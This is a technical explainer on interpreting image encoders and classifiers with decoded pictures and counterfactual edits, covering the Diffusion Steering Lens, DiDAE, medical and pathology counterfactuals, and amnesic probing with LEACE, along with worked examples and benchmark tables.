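Takatsuki and colleagues applied the Diffusion Lens to CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 blocks, and decoded the results with Kandinsky 2.2. The pictures began to resemble the input photograph only around layer 30. Earlier layers may still contain information about the photograph, either in the patch tokens or in a form that the decoder, trained only on final embeddings, can't use.

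### Isolating one attention head

Each block of this encoder contains 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Takatsuki and colleagues also tried decoding the output of single heads directly. A few pictures made sense, such as a snake from a head in the last block. But many heads gave similar pictures that didn't resemble the input or match those from the residual stream.

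A likely reason is that the final normalisation never receives one head's output alone in normal use. Normalisation also removes differences in size. Before the learned scale and offset, both (0.1, −0.1) and (10, −10) become (1, −1), so a head that contributes almost nothing can produce as strong a picture as one that dominates the total. *From What to How* (2025) reports related problems when researchers interpret CLIP's components with the logit lens, the language-model method that inspired the Diffusion Lens.

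Takatsuki and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and record the chosen head's output, x.
2. Run it on an image of random noise and record the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Call the chosen head's output x*.
3. In the noise run, replace x* with x* + α · (x − x*), where α is 100.
4. Hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run.
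5. Decode the final embedding with Kandinsky 2.2.

Since nothing after the head can react to the change, the residual stream at the end is

r′ = r* + α · (x − x*)

where r* is the final stream of the unmodified noise run. Subtracting x* removes whatever the head outputs for any image, which may be why the heads' pictures had looked so alike. Step 4 excludes indirect effects, in which the head influences the embedding by changing the input to later blocks. A head that matters mainly in this way will look unimportant.

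The large α makes the head's contribution visible. Pictures were noisy at low values of α and stable above 10. But at large α, the normalisation removes most differences in the size of the contributions, so the picture shows what a head contributes but not how much.

Takatsuki and colleagues checked the method by removing heads from the encoder. If the pictures are accurate, removing a head whose picture resembles the input should change the embedding more than removing one whose picture doesn't. This was generally true, and the relationship was clearer than with direct decoding. Some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input still had little effect when removed, possibly because other parts of the network compensated.

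For a more specific test, they placed an object such as a flower over an ImageNet photograph. They used a vision-language model to find the heads whose pictures clearly had a flower as their main subject, then removed those heads, starting from the last layer. The embedding moved back towards that of the photograph without the flower. It moved further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and almost as far as when they chose heads by measuring the effect of each removal.

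This is good evidence that the pictures can show which heads carry information about an object. It is weaker evidence for the details in each picture, because the test used only a yes-or-no judgement about the main subject and the visualisations covered eight photographs. Takatsuki and colleagues caution that steering may change the content of a head's output and that the decoder may add artefacts.

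## Linking an edit to a classifier's decision

A picture decoded from an edited embedding suggests what the edit means, but a classifier may not use the edited part of the embedding. One can test this by making an edit that should change the classifier's decision and checking whether it does. This is easiest when the classifier head is linear.

### Crossing a linear boundary

A linear head that chooses between two classes computes the score

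s(h) = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and the embeddings with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Moving the embedding a distance δ along a direction v adds δ(w · v) to the score. To reverse the score, we solve

s(h) + δ(w · v) = −s(h)

With b = 0, the solution is

δ = −2(w · h) / (w · v)

and the edited embedding is h′ = h + δv. Half of this step would take it exactly to the boundary. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* used the full step to make counterfactual images for a given classifier.

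Take w = (1, 2), h = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1). The score is 3 + 2 = 5 and w · v is 2, so δ = −10/2 = −5. The edited embedding is (3, −4), and its score is 3 − 8 = −5.

The shortest edit that reverses the score runs along w. Here it leads to (1, −3), a distance of 4.47. If v is at an angle θ to w, the distance is 4.47 / |cos θ|, which is 8.9 at 60 degrees and 256 at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees, no edit along v can reverse the score, because moving along v doesn't affect it.

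Almost any direction reverses a linear head's decision if the step is long enough, so a reversal matters only if the step stays within the range of real images. If the second number in real embeddings never falls below −1, the largest realistic edit along v takes h to (3, −1), where the score is still 1.

A direct test of an edit feeds h′ into the classifier head, while a round-trip test decodes h′ into an image and runs the whole classifier on that image. The formula guarantees a flip only in the direct test, because the decoded image may show only part of the edit or include other changes.

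### Medical images

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion autoencoder on unlabelled scans and then a linear classifier on its semantic code of 512 numbers. To make a counterfactual image, they reflected the code across the classifier's boundary, to an equal distance on the other side. They then decoded the reflected code with the original noise code.

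Atad and colleagues also used the distance from the boundary to estimate a condition's severity. Radiologists grade collapsed vertebrae in CT scans from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe), so they fitted a straight line from distance to grade using the average distances of healthy and severe cases. Suppose healthy vertebrae have an average distance of −2 and severe ones 4. A vertebra at a distance of 1 then gets a grade of 1.5, and moving its code to a distance of 2 should produce a picture of the same vertebra at grade 2.

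The linear classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network trained directly on labelled images. Grading was less accurate. The straight-line method achieved an average F1 score of 0.51 out of 1 at best, while the DenseNet121 scored 0.65. In detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.83 and the DenseNet121 had 0.81.

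Some of the images showed that the classifier had learned more than the fracture itself. When Atad and colleagues edited an image of a vertebra far in the healthy direction, part of a lung appeared beside it. Fractures are less common in the upper spine, next to the lungs, so the healthy direction also encoded a higher position in the spine. In another example, the target vertebra stayed the same while its neighbour collapsed.

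A clinician who reviewed the pictures found other problems. An intervertebral disc that was supposed to show grade 5, the most severe, looked more like grade 2. Retinas became blurrier as the edits made them look healthier, and one edit removed only part of the swelling around a brain tumour. These failures could come from the classifier's direction or from the decoder, and the pictures alone don't show which.

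Atad and colleagues trained this encoder together with the decoder, so the pictures explain only that encoder and its classifier, not the DenseNet121 or any network a hospital already uses.

The same is true of MoPaDi, a method for microscope images of tissue that Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. MoPaDi also trains its own encoder and decoder together. One of its classifiers is a logistic regression that sorts small image tiles into nine tissue types, and the edit follows the classifier's weights for the target class.

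Many diagnoses apply to a patient rather than a tile. An example is microsatellite instability, a biomarker in colorectal cancer. For these, MoPaDi uses a classifier that takes many tiles from one patient, gives each a weight and makes a single prediction. This classifier is nonlinear, so no single w applies to every tile. MoPaDi computes the gradient d of the target class's score with respect to one influential tile's embedding and moves along it:

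h′ = h + α · 512 · d

Here α sets the strength of the edit and 512 is the length of the embedding. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest at h, but that direction may change along the way, so a long step may not cross the boundary. To evaluate MoPaDi, Žigutytė and colleagues therefore count how many tiles change class and repeat the test with independent classifiers. They report that changes in tissue structure accounted for the shifts in predicted microsatellite instability more than changes in staining did. They present the images as explanations of the classifier and don't claim that the images reveal the biology of the disease.

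In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on an existing pathology encoder's embeddings of 141 million tiles. They edited the features of the tiles that a classifier weighted most and decoded the results with a diffusion model. As a round-trip test, they then re-encoded every tile the edit had affected and ran the same classifier again.

The amount of tissue that needed editing varied greatly across 134 slides. In normal colon tissue, editing about 6 percent of the tiles brought the predicted probability of a tumour close to 1. In head and neck cancer, changing the prediction from "no human papillomavirus" to "papillomavirus" required editing half of the tiles, and editing all of them raised the probability to only about 0.7. In one region, raising the edit to 40 percent of full strength increased the target probability from 0.021 to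 0.999. Raising it further to full strength barely changed the probability but almost tripled the activity of the target feature, so the strongest edits exaggerated the tissue changes far beyond what was needed to change the prediction.

Six pathologists, who didn't know which method had produced each image, judged SCALE's images more plausible in 91.7 percent of comparisons. But Qin and colleagues made these images by moving towards a prototype that covers many features at once. Changing a single feature often caused unintended changes or visible artefacts. When an edit flips the classifier's decision, it therefore shows that the combined changes affect the classifier, but not which part of them is responsible.

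### How DiDAE ranks features

An edit along the classifier's weights has the same problem. In the earlier example, the shortest edit changed h from (3, 1) to (1, −3). If the first number stood for hair colour and the second for gender, both would change in the picture, and we couldn't tell how much each contributed to the classifier's decision. DiDAE instead takes a dictionary of directions and edits the embedding along one direction at a time.

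The dictionary belongs to a frozen encoder such as CLIP, but the classifier under study may be a different network. DiDAE therefore distils the classifier into the encoder's embedding space by fitting a linear function of the embedding to the classifier's scores. The fit can capture only what the encoder represents, so if a classifier relies on a faint scanner pattern that CLIP's embedding doesn't encode, DiDAE will miss it.

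In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, this procedure also searches a large dictionary for the features that affect a classifier:

1. For each image i, take the difference y_i between the classifier's scores for the two classes, and the list a_i of the embedding's coefficients along the dictionary's directions. Find weights β and a constant b that minimise the average of (β · a_i + b − y_i)² plus λ · Σ|β_k|. The second term sets most weights to zero, and the features with non-zero weights become the candidates.
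2. For each image and candidate, move the feature's coefficient to the lowest or highest value found among real images, whichever brings the fitted score closer to the boundary. Discard the edit if the score doesn't cross it.
3. Decode the edited embedding with the photograph's noise code and run the real classifier on the picture.
4. If the decision changed, re-encode the picture and check that the feature's coefficient moved in the requested direction.
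5. Count the edits that pass both tests, called verified flips, and rank the features by this count.

The boundary formula now serves only as the test in step 2. When no change to a single feature within its range crosses the boundary, DiDAE can lower one feature and raise another in the same edit. In one experiment, such an edit replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass.

When two features usually occur together, the penalty in step 1 tends to keep one and give the other a weight of zero. A feature's absence from the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

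### Rail tracks and water jets

One experiment used a linear classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet, based on embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The dictionary was a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features, trained on CLIP embeddings. Because the classifier takes DINOv3 embeddings, it can't be applied directly to an edited CLIP embedding. The edited embedding must first be decoded into an image, which DINOv3 then embeds.

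The most active feature in these photographs was "trains", which doesn't help distinguish two kinds of railway car. Ranked by verified flips, "bin" came first, followed by rail tracks (40 flips) and graffiti. The pictures showed that "bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the label. Earlier research had found graffiti to be a misleading cue for freight cars, but the finding about tracks was new. The "tracks" feature produced a view down a receding track, often with no car, and the classifier labeled such an empty track a freight car.

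These edits often rearranged the whole scene, so the tracks may not be the only reason for the flips. Step 4 checks only the direction in which one coefficient moved, not how far it moved or whether others moved with it. Repeating the procedure with random directions of the same length would show how many verified flips occur even when the edit doesn't target a meaningful feature.

In a second experiment, the researchers knew which feature the ranking should find, because they had chosen training photographs in which fireboats had water jets and lifeboats didn't. The ranking put the jet first. Of the jet's 444 edits that crossed the fitted boundary, 109 changed the real classifier's decision, and 92 of those passed the check on the coefficient. A feature named "hertfordshire" had the second most edits that crossed the fitted boundary, at 309, but only 4 verified flips, so a ranking based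 on the fitted function alone would have put it far too high.

A third test used synthetic pictures of three-digit numbers. The number that defined the class and the planted false cue ranked in the top two, and every other feature scored zero. These controls are good evidence that DiDAE can find a strong cue when the dictionary contains a matching feature. They are less informative about weaker cues in ordinary data, such as the rail tracks.

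### Repairing the classifier

Once a misleading cue has been found with the ranking, the counterfactual images can be used to retrain the classifier, a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women, and turning a dark-haired man into a dark-haired woman changes its answer to "blond". A teacher, which may be a person or another classifier, labels the edited picture "not blond" because the hair is still dark, and adds it to the training set. If the edit did make the hair blond, the teacher discards the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

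With DiDAE, a teacher can judge each direction once, from a group of examples, instead of judging every picture. This saves a lot of work, but the quality of the repair depends on how cleanly the directions separate. On synthetic squares, judging directions worked as well as judging each picture. For blond hair in CelebA, it lowered the Gain, which is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes, from 32.7 to 20.9 percent. Gain is calculated from accuracy averaged over groups such as blond men and dark-haired women.

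Average group accuracy on the fireboats rose from 95.5 to 98.1 percent. Most of the improvement was on images without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent. This is what one would expect if the classifier had relied on the jet.

For the railway cars, average group accuracy rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, a Gain of 21.6 percent. The test photographs with tracks included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, and before the repair the classifier got one of each wrong. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so classifying one more of the 28 freight cars correctly would raise it by about 0.9 points, roughly the whole improvement. The improvement is consistent with a successful repair but too small to establish one.

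### Valid and adversarial flips

ACE and FastDiME, like DiME, use the classifier's gradients to search over pixels. They need no embedding or dictionary and work on an unmodified classifier, but the search can produce an adversarial example.

To detect this, the DiDAE papers train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first. A flip counts as valid if both classifiers assign the new picture to the target class. A pattern that exploits the first classifier's exact weights will usually fail on the second, while a real change of hair colour should affect both.

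SCE, a slower gradient-based method from the same lead author, did best by this measure in the January benchmark. It smooths the classifier's gradients and limits each edit to part of the image. On the synthetic squares, 36.0 percent of SCE's pictures were valid flips, compared with 17.5 percent of DiDAE's. On CelebA, the figures were 92.0 and 42.0 percent. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* suggests that DDIM inversion lost detail and that some edits fell outside the range the decoder could handle.

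The October version limits each edit to the observed range and uses a different inversion, which reconstructs the original photograph exactly by storing the noise needed at every step. DiDAE's rate on the squares rose to 81.9 percent, but SCE's also rose, to 92.1 percent. The newer benchmark gives each photograph two attempts and counts the one with the higher target score, so the two sets of figures don't show how much the limit and the new inversion helped.

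The October results for blond hair in CelebA cover more methods. "Focus" is the entanglement score from the section on directions. A higher score means that hair colour and gender changed more separately.

| Method | Photographs with a valid flip | Share of flips that were valid | Focus | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | 47.4 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 25.0% | 32.7% | 46.7 | 0.03 |
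| FastDiME | 8.4% | 28.5% | 35.3 | 1.5 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 29.5 | 0.02 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, one direction | 53.6% | 95.4% | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | 61.1 | 14.3 |

DiME changed the first classifier's decision for nearly every photograph, but about four in five of its flips failed on the second classifier. Most were probably adversarial. DiDAE flipped fewer photographs, and a much larger share of those flips were valid.

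Many of DiDAE's failures occur because the classifier in this test had learned to use both hair colour and gender. Suppose that each attribute adds 1 to the score for "blond" or subtracts 1 from it. A blond woman scores 2, and changing only her hair lowers the score to 0, which leaves the decision undetermined. The decision may therefore not flip, even though the edit worked as intended and the classifier does use hair colour. An edit that changes both attributes flips the decision reliably but doesn't separate their effects.

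A high rate of valid flips can also be misleading. SCE often painted unnatural-looking masks and textures on the faces, yet both classifiers' predictions flipped. Both were trained on the same task, so they may share weaknesses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* acknowledges this and leaves a blinded human study of unfiltered images to future work. For now, it gives most weight to Gain, arguing that a classifier would learn nothing from meaningless patterns.

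SCE had a higher Gain than DiDAE on the squares (90.6 percent to 77.0) but a lower one on CelebA (23.4 to 35.5). On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, DiDAE averaged 35.0 to SCE's 22.2, but its results varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE had only one run. The DiDAE team ran all the methods itself, using the published default settings for its competitors. Gain also depends on the teacher, which here was a classifier trained without the misleading cue, and someone repairing a real classifier usually doesn't have such a teacher.

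DiDAE makes pictures faster than SCE, but how much faster depends on the data. In January, DiDAE made 64 pictures of squares per second and SCE made 0.02, which led to a claim of "up to 3200×". In the October figures, DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on squares, 700 times on CelebA and 17 times on Camelyon17. FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE on Camelyon17, at 0.43 pictures per second compared with 0.35. These figures exclude the time to train the diffusion model, which every method in the comparison needs. Speed matters most for ranking features or repairing a classifier, which takes hundreds of pictures. A minute per picture may be acceptable for explaining one important decision.

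Other methods are also fast because they avoid gradients, including Global Counterfactual Directions (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024). According to the October DiDAE paper, this method uses one edit direction for each classifier. The benchmark used the diffusion autoencoder in the table as a stand-in because it does the same. The stand-in was slightly faster than DiDAE and almost all its flips were valid, but it changed hair colour and gender together. On the squares, it produced no flips. The comparison supports the argument that a single direction mixes correlated attributes, but it doesn't measure how well Global Counterfactual Directions itself performs.

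### Testing the requested change first

In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) start with a specific change to the tissue and then measure how a classifier responds. They argue that edits aimed at a target prediction may alter several correlated attributes, making it hard to tell which one the classifier responded to. Their diffusion model generates tissue images from a map of where five types of cell should be and from 16 numbers describing the cell nuclei and the stain colour. Users can, for instance, enlarge the nuclei while keeping the map, the stain settings and the starting noise the same.

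They use an image to probe a classifier only after checking that the requested change can be recovered from the image. For each map, the model generates eight candidates from different noise codes. CellViT++, a program that finds and classifies cells, compares each candidate with the map, and the best match is given to the classifier. The classifier's output isn't used to choose the image, so the selection can't favour images that happen to change its decision.

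The checks were mostly successful. Over 1,000 images, the rank correlation between the requested and recovered number of cells was 0.95 when measured with CellViT++, and 0.91 and 0.93 with two other programs that had no role in selecting the images. For individual cell types, the average correlation was only 0.61 with CellViT++. When one property of the nuclei or stain was varied at a time, the recovered values nearly always followed the requested order. But these results are averages, and the best of eight candidates may still be poor. Requiring a minimum score for every image would be a stricter test.

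Singhal and Rai then tested classifiers that predict breast cancer subtypes. For the most accurate one, built on the pathology encoder UNI2-h, enlarging or shrinking the nuclei changed the predicted subtype in 36 percent of cases. Changing the brightness of the stain, which should not affect the prediction, changed it in 35 percent of cases, and rotating the image changed it in 15 percent.

They summarise such results by dividing the average response to four biological changes by the average response to staining and rotation. A ratio above 1 suggests that biology matters more. The ratio for this classifier is 1.28, but it exceeds 1 only because the response to rotation is low. With staining alone in the denominator, the published figures give 0.92. The ratio also depends on how strong each change is, and there is no obvious way to match a difference in nuclear size with a difference in stain.

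CPathOGen can test only properties that its cell maps and 16 numbers describe. It doesn't edit an embedding, so it can't show what an unnamed direction or feature represents. Its check would still help with embedding edits. If an edit is supposed to enlarge nuclei, a separate program can measure them in the decoded picture before anyone runs the classifier. This would catch cases where the feature's coefficient changed but the nuclei stayed the same size.

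## What the images can and cannot show about what a model uses

Suppose an edit along some direction adds glasses to a decoded face, and a classifier's answer then changes from "young" to "old". Three possible conclusions each need their own evidence: that the embedding encodes glasses, that the direction carries information about them, and that the classifier's decision depends on them.

An embedding encodes an attribute if the attribute can be recovered from it, for example with a probe. A direction carries the attribute if moving embeddings along it changes the attribute and little else. A classifier's decision depends on the attribute if changing the attribute alone changes the decision. Images can support the first two claims without a classifier, but testing the third requires running one.

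### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that an embedding contains some information, but the rest of the model may ignore it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses the grammatical information in its embeddings. They removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final embeddings and measured how often it still predicted the right word. If the model uses a property, removing it should make the predictions worse. This test is direct because the edited embedding goes straight to the prediction layer, and it is carried out on a whole data set.

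The researchers removed a property from the embeddings with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this with a new classifier on what remained until no classifier did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

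| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency (41 types) | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing information about grammatical dependencies, so the large drop in performance in that case is weak evidence that BERT uses them.

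These results apply only to the edited layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about phrase endings did the most damage at layer 6. Similarly, a direct test on a vision model's final embedding shows only what the head uses. An attribute that the head ignores may still have influenced the encoder's earlier layers.

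Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar mismatches in a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. They took pairs of images with different numbers of shapes, copied a token from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, a probe could predict the count from a shape's token with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying these tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes on these tokens were much less accurate, yet copying a token could change the answer from 1 to 2. A decoder trained on the last layer's patch tokens might therefore draw the right number of shapes from information that no longer affects the answer.

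Probe accuracy can also fail to show where a model uses the information a probe detects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, were at their maximum accuracy in every layer, but edits had their largest effect at the fifth layer.

### How removal can give the wrong answer

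Amnesic probing depends on removing only the intended property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can fail even when the property has its own number in the embedding that predicts it perfectly. The probe may still give weight to a correlated property, and INLP then damages that property too.

In a small example, the first number in an embedding is positive for doctors and negative for teachers, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The data contain three women, with embeddings (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and three men, with embeddings (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3). A head that uses only the first number gets all six professions right.

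A gender probe could classify everyone correctly using only the second number, with the closest person at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies everyone correctly, and its closest person is 1.41 away. Training that favours a wide margin therefore produces the probe that uses both numbers. Projecting out its direction subtracts the average of the two numbers from each, which turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). The head now gets two professions right and two wrong, and its score for the other two is exactly zero. From this drop in accuracy, amnesic probing would lead us to conclude wrongly that the head used gender.

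LEACE, the removal method from the section on directions, handles this example better. It changes (1, 3) to about (0.53, −0.32), and the first number keeps its sign for all six people.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with both methods. Word accuracy without removal was again 94.1 percent.

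| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. This isn't surprising, since INLP applied 779 projections for dependencies to embeddings of only 768 numbers. LEACE removed 41 directions and did more damage than its random control every time. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model after LEACE, accuracy rose to nearly 97 percent, which suggests that the loss came mainly from the missing property.

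The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech therefore still holds despite the objection, but the effect is much smaller than it first seemed. For the 12 types, accuracy falls by about 4 points with LEACE, compared with 32 in the original experiment. Similarly, an image edit that damages other information along with the target attribute can make a classifier seem to rely on that attribute more than it does.

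Changing an attribute's value may be safer than removing the attribute. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared both approaches in language models and found that replacing the value was more complete and more reliable. Every method it tested still had a trade-off between changing the target property completely and leaving other properties unchanged.

### When the direct and round-trip tests disagree

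The direct test of an edit, which skips the picture, and the round-trip test can give opposite results.

Let h₁ be hair colour and h₂ be make-up. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8. The head's score is h₁, and a positive score means "blond". We start with a face at (−0.5, −1) and add make-up by raising h₂ to 2. In the direct test, the score stays at −0.5, so the head doesn't use h₂.

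The decoder, however, learned from faces in which make-up and blond hair usually occur together. Among faces with h₂ = 2, the average hair colour is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Suppose the decoder draws hair halfway between the requested value and this average, and draws the make-up correctly. Re-encoding the two pictures then gives:

- (−0.65, −1) for the unedited embedding, because (−0.5 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.65
- (0.55, 2) for the edited embedding, because (−0.5 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.55

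The score rises from −0.65 to 0.55, and the classifier's answer changes to "blond". From the round-trip test alone, we might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses make-up. Checking that h₂ moved as requested wouldn't reveal the mistake. For a flip to count as verified, DiDAE also requires a fitted function of the embedding to cross its boundary. This would rule out the edit if the fitted function gave h₂ no weight.

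We can find the cause by splitting the change between the two re-encoded pictures into a requested part and a remainder:

f(x̂′) − f(x̂) = s · (h′ − h) + r

Here s is the share of the edit that survives, as in the re-encoding check, and r is every other change. For a linear head with weights w, the change in the score is

s · w · (h′ − h) + w · r

In the example, the re-encoded pictures differ by (1.2, 3) and the requested change is (0, 3), so s is 1 and the remainder r is (1.2, 0). The requested part adds nothing to the score and the remainder adds 1.2, so the remainder caused the whole flip.

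The remainder can come from the encoder as well as the decoder. If adding make-up to a real photograph raises h₁ while the hair stays the same, the whole classifier depends on make-up, even though its head ignores h₂. To tell these cases apart, one can measure hair colour in the decoded pictures, as Singhal and Rai measure cell nuclei before they run a classifier. If the hair has changed, one can restore its original colour with an image editor and run the classifier again.

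An edit can also change the decision without changing the image. Let the score be h₁ + 2h₃, and suppose the decoder's output doesn't depend on h₃, just as RCDM's output doesn't depend on directions that its first layer discards. If h₁ is −0.5, raising h₃ from 0 to 0.5 changes the score from −0.5 to 0.5, which flips the decision in the direct test. But the decoder produces the same image if the noise is the same, so the decision can't flip in the round-trip test.

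Whether the head uses h₃ in practice depends on how much h₃ varies among real images. If its standard deviation is 0.5, it contributes as much variation to the score as h₁ does. If its standard deviation is 0.01, the edit moved h₃ by 50 standard deviations, so the flip provides almost no information about real photographs.

| Direct test | Round-trip test | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Decision changes | The classifier uses the edited information, if the step is realistic and the remainder r has little effect |
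| No change | Decision changes | The decoder changed something else, or the encoder registers the attribute along other directions too |
| Decision changes | No change | The decoder ignored part of the edit, or h′ is an off-distribution embedding |
| No change | No change | The classifier doesn't use the direction, or another source of the same information keeps the decision unchanged |

Only the first pair supports the claim that the model uses the attribute, and we still have to establish what the edit changed. The prediction may also flip because of an adversarial pattern in the generated image when that image is passed back through the model, so the attribute should change visibly in the picture.

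A model's prediction can also flip by chance, when an unrelated change alters an image close to the decision boundary. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, using synthetic pictures of two kinds of animal made of blocks. They could change one attribute at a time and knew which attributes predicted the class in the training data.

| Attribute | Predicts the class in training | Predictions that flip | Median change in score | R² |
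|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | No | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score changes that a straight line can predict from the change in the attribute. Bending the body flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the shape of the blocks, but it moved the score up or down at random. An experiment with edited embeddings should therefore report the average signed change in the score as well as the number of flips, and compare both with the results of edits of the same length in random directions.

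### What matters for a picture may not matter for the task

Decoders and sparse autoencoders are trained for accurate reconstruction, and the features that matter most for reconstruction may be unimportant to a classifier. Suppose a background feature has a variance of 9 and a wheel feature has a variance of 0.1. Keeping only the background feature preserves about 99 percent of the variance but loses the information needed to identify a vehicle by its wheels.

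In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in CLIP using sparse autoencoders. In one version, replacing CLIP's embeddings with an autoencoder's reconstructions reduced accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 56.6 to 36.3 percent. The reconstructions had lost information that CLIP needed for the task.

Their method, VS2, keeps the original embedding and amplifies all the active features equally:

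h′ = h + α · (ĥ − b)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, b is close to the average embedding, and α sets the strength. VS2 then rescales h′ to the length of h. The edit moves each embedding away from the average and emphasises whatever makes the image unusual. It raised accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points without labels.

A second version, VS2++, emphasises features that are common among similar images of the same class and suppresses those common among similar images of other classes. When these similar images were correctly labelled, accuracy rose by up to 21.4 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues take the difference between 4.1 and 21.4 as evidence that the features important for reconstruction are often not the ones most useful for the task.

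However, much of the larger gain probably comes from the labelled neighbours. Making the same comparison with CLIP embeddings instead of sparse features raised accuracy by 20.2 points in the same test. On Tiny-ImageNet, this simpler method did better than VS2++. The drop in accuracy after reconstruction is more direct evidence for the claim.

Counterfactual images have a similar bias. The visibility of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the classifier's decision. A change to the background covers many pixels and is easy to notice, but a small change to a wheel may matter more.

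### Viewing direction in PixArt-α

Even when later parts of a model use a direction, it may not control the output as expected. An experiment in *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) on PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion model, provides evidence on all three claims.

Ding rendered scenes of two spheres from different camera positions, keeping the centre of each sphere at the same pixel. A probe on PixArt-α's internal features recovered the viewing direction with an average error of 4.5 degrees. A small network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows had an error of 2.4 degrees, so the probe's accuracy didn't show that the features contained more than these measurements. For camera positions outside the range used for training, the probe's error rose only to 6.5 degrees, while the small network's rose to 63.4. This is better evidence that PixArt-α encodes viewing direction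 in a form that generalises.

The information about viewing direction lay largely in a plane in the features of the model's sixth block. When Ding replaced the coordinates in this plane with their average values, the error in decoding the viewing direction from the next block rose from 7 to 37 degrees. Doing the same to a random plane left the error at 7 degrees. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about viewing direction through this plane.

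But setting the plane's coordinates to a new direction during image generation didn't turn the scene as requested. When Ding asked for rotations of 90 and 180 degrees, the view moved by at most 7 degrees. Instead, the edit changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture. Ding suggests that the view depends on evidence across the floor, shadows and background, which an edit to features at the spheres can't reach.

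The steering test covered only the 8 of 16 images that DDIM inversion reproduced faithfully, and it edited only features at the two objects. Editing a wider area might still turn the view. The model under study was also the image generator, so we can't infer from the failure how often edits to a separate encoder's embedding behave this way. But the failure shows that the visible change after an edit may differ from the one the direction's label suggests.

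### What people learn from the pictures

People also have to interpret the images correctly, and the few relevant studies give reason for caution. In the main study by Sixt and colleagues, 240 participants judged which attributes mattered to a classifier of the block animals. Some saw counterfactual images and others saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Both groups did about equally well overall, though the counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify.

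These counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can turn any edited embedding back into an image exactly, so decoder errors can't explain why the counterfactuals had no overall advantage. One possible reason is that the edits followed the classifier's weights, so several attributes could change at once. Edits along one direction at a time might be easier to interpret, but the study didn't test this.

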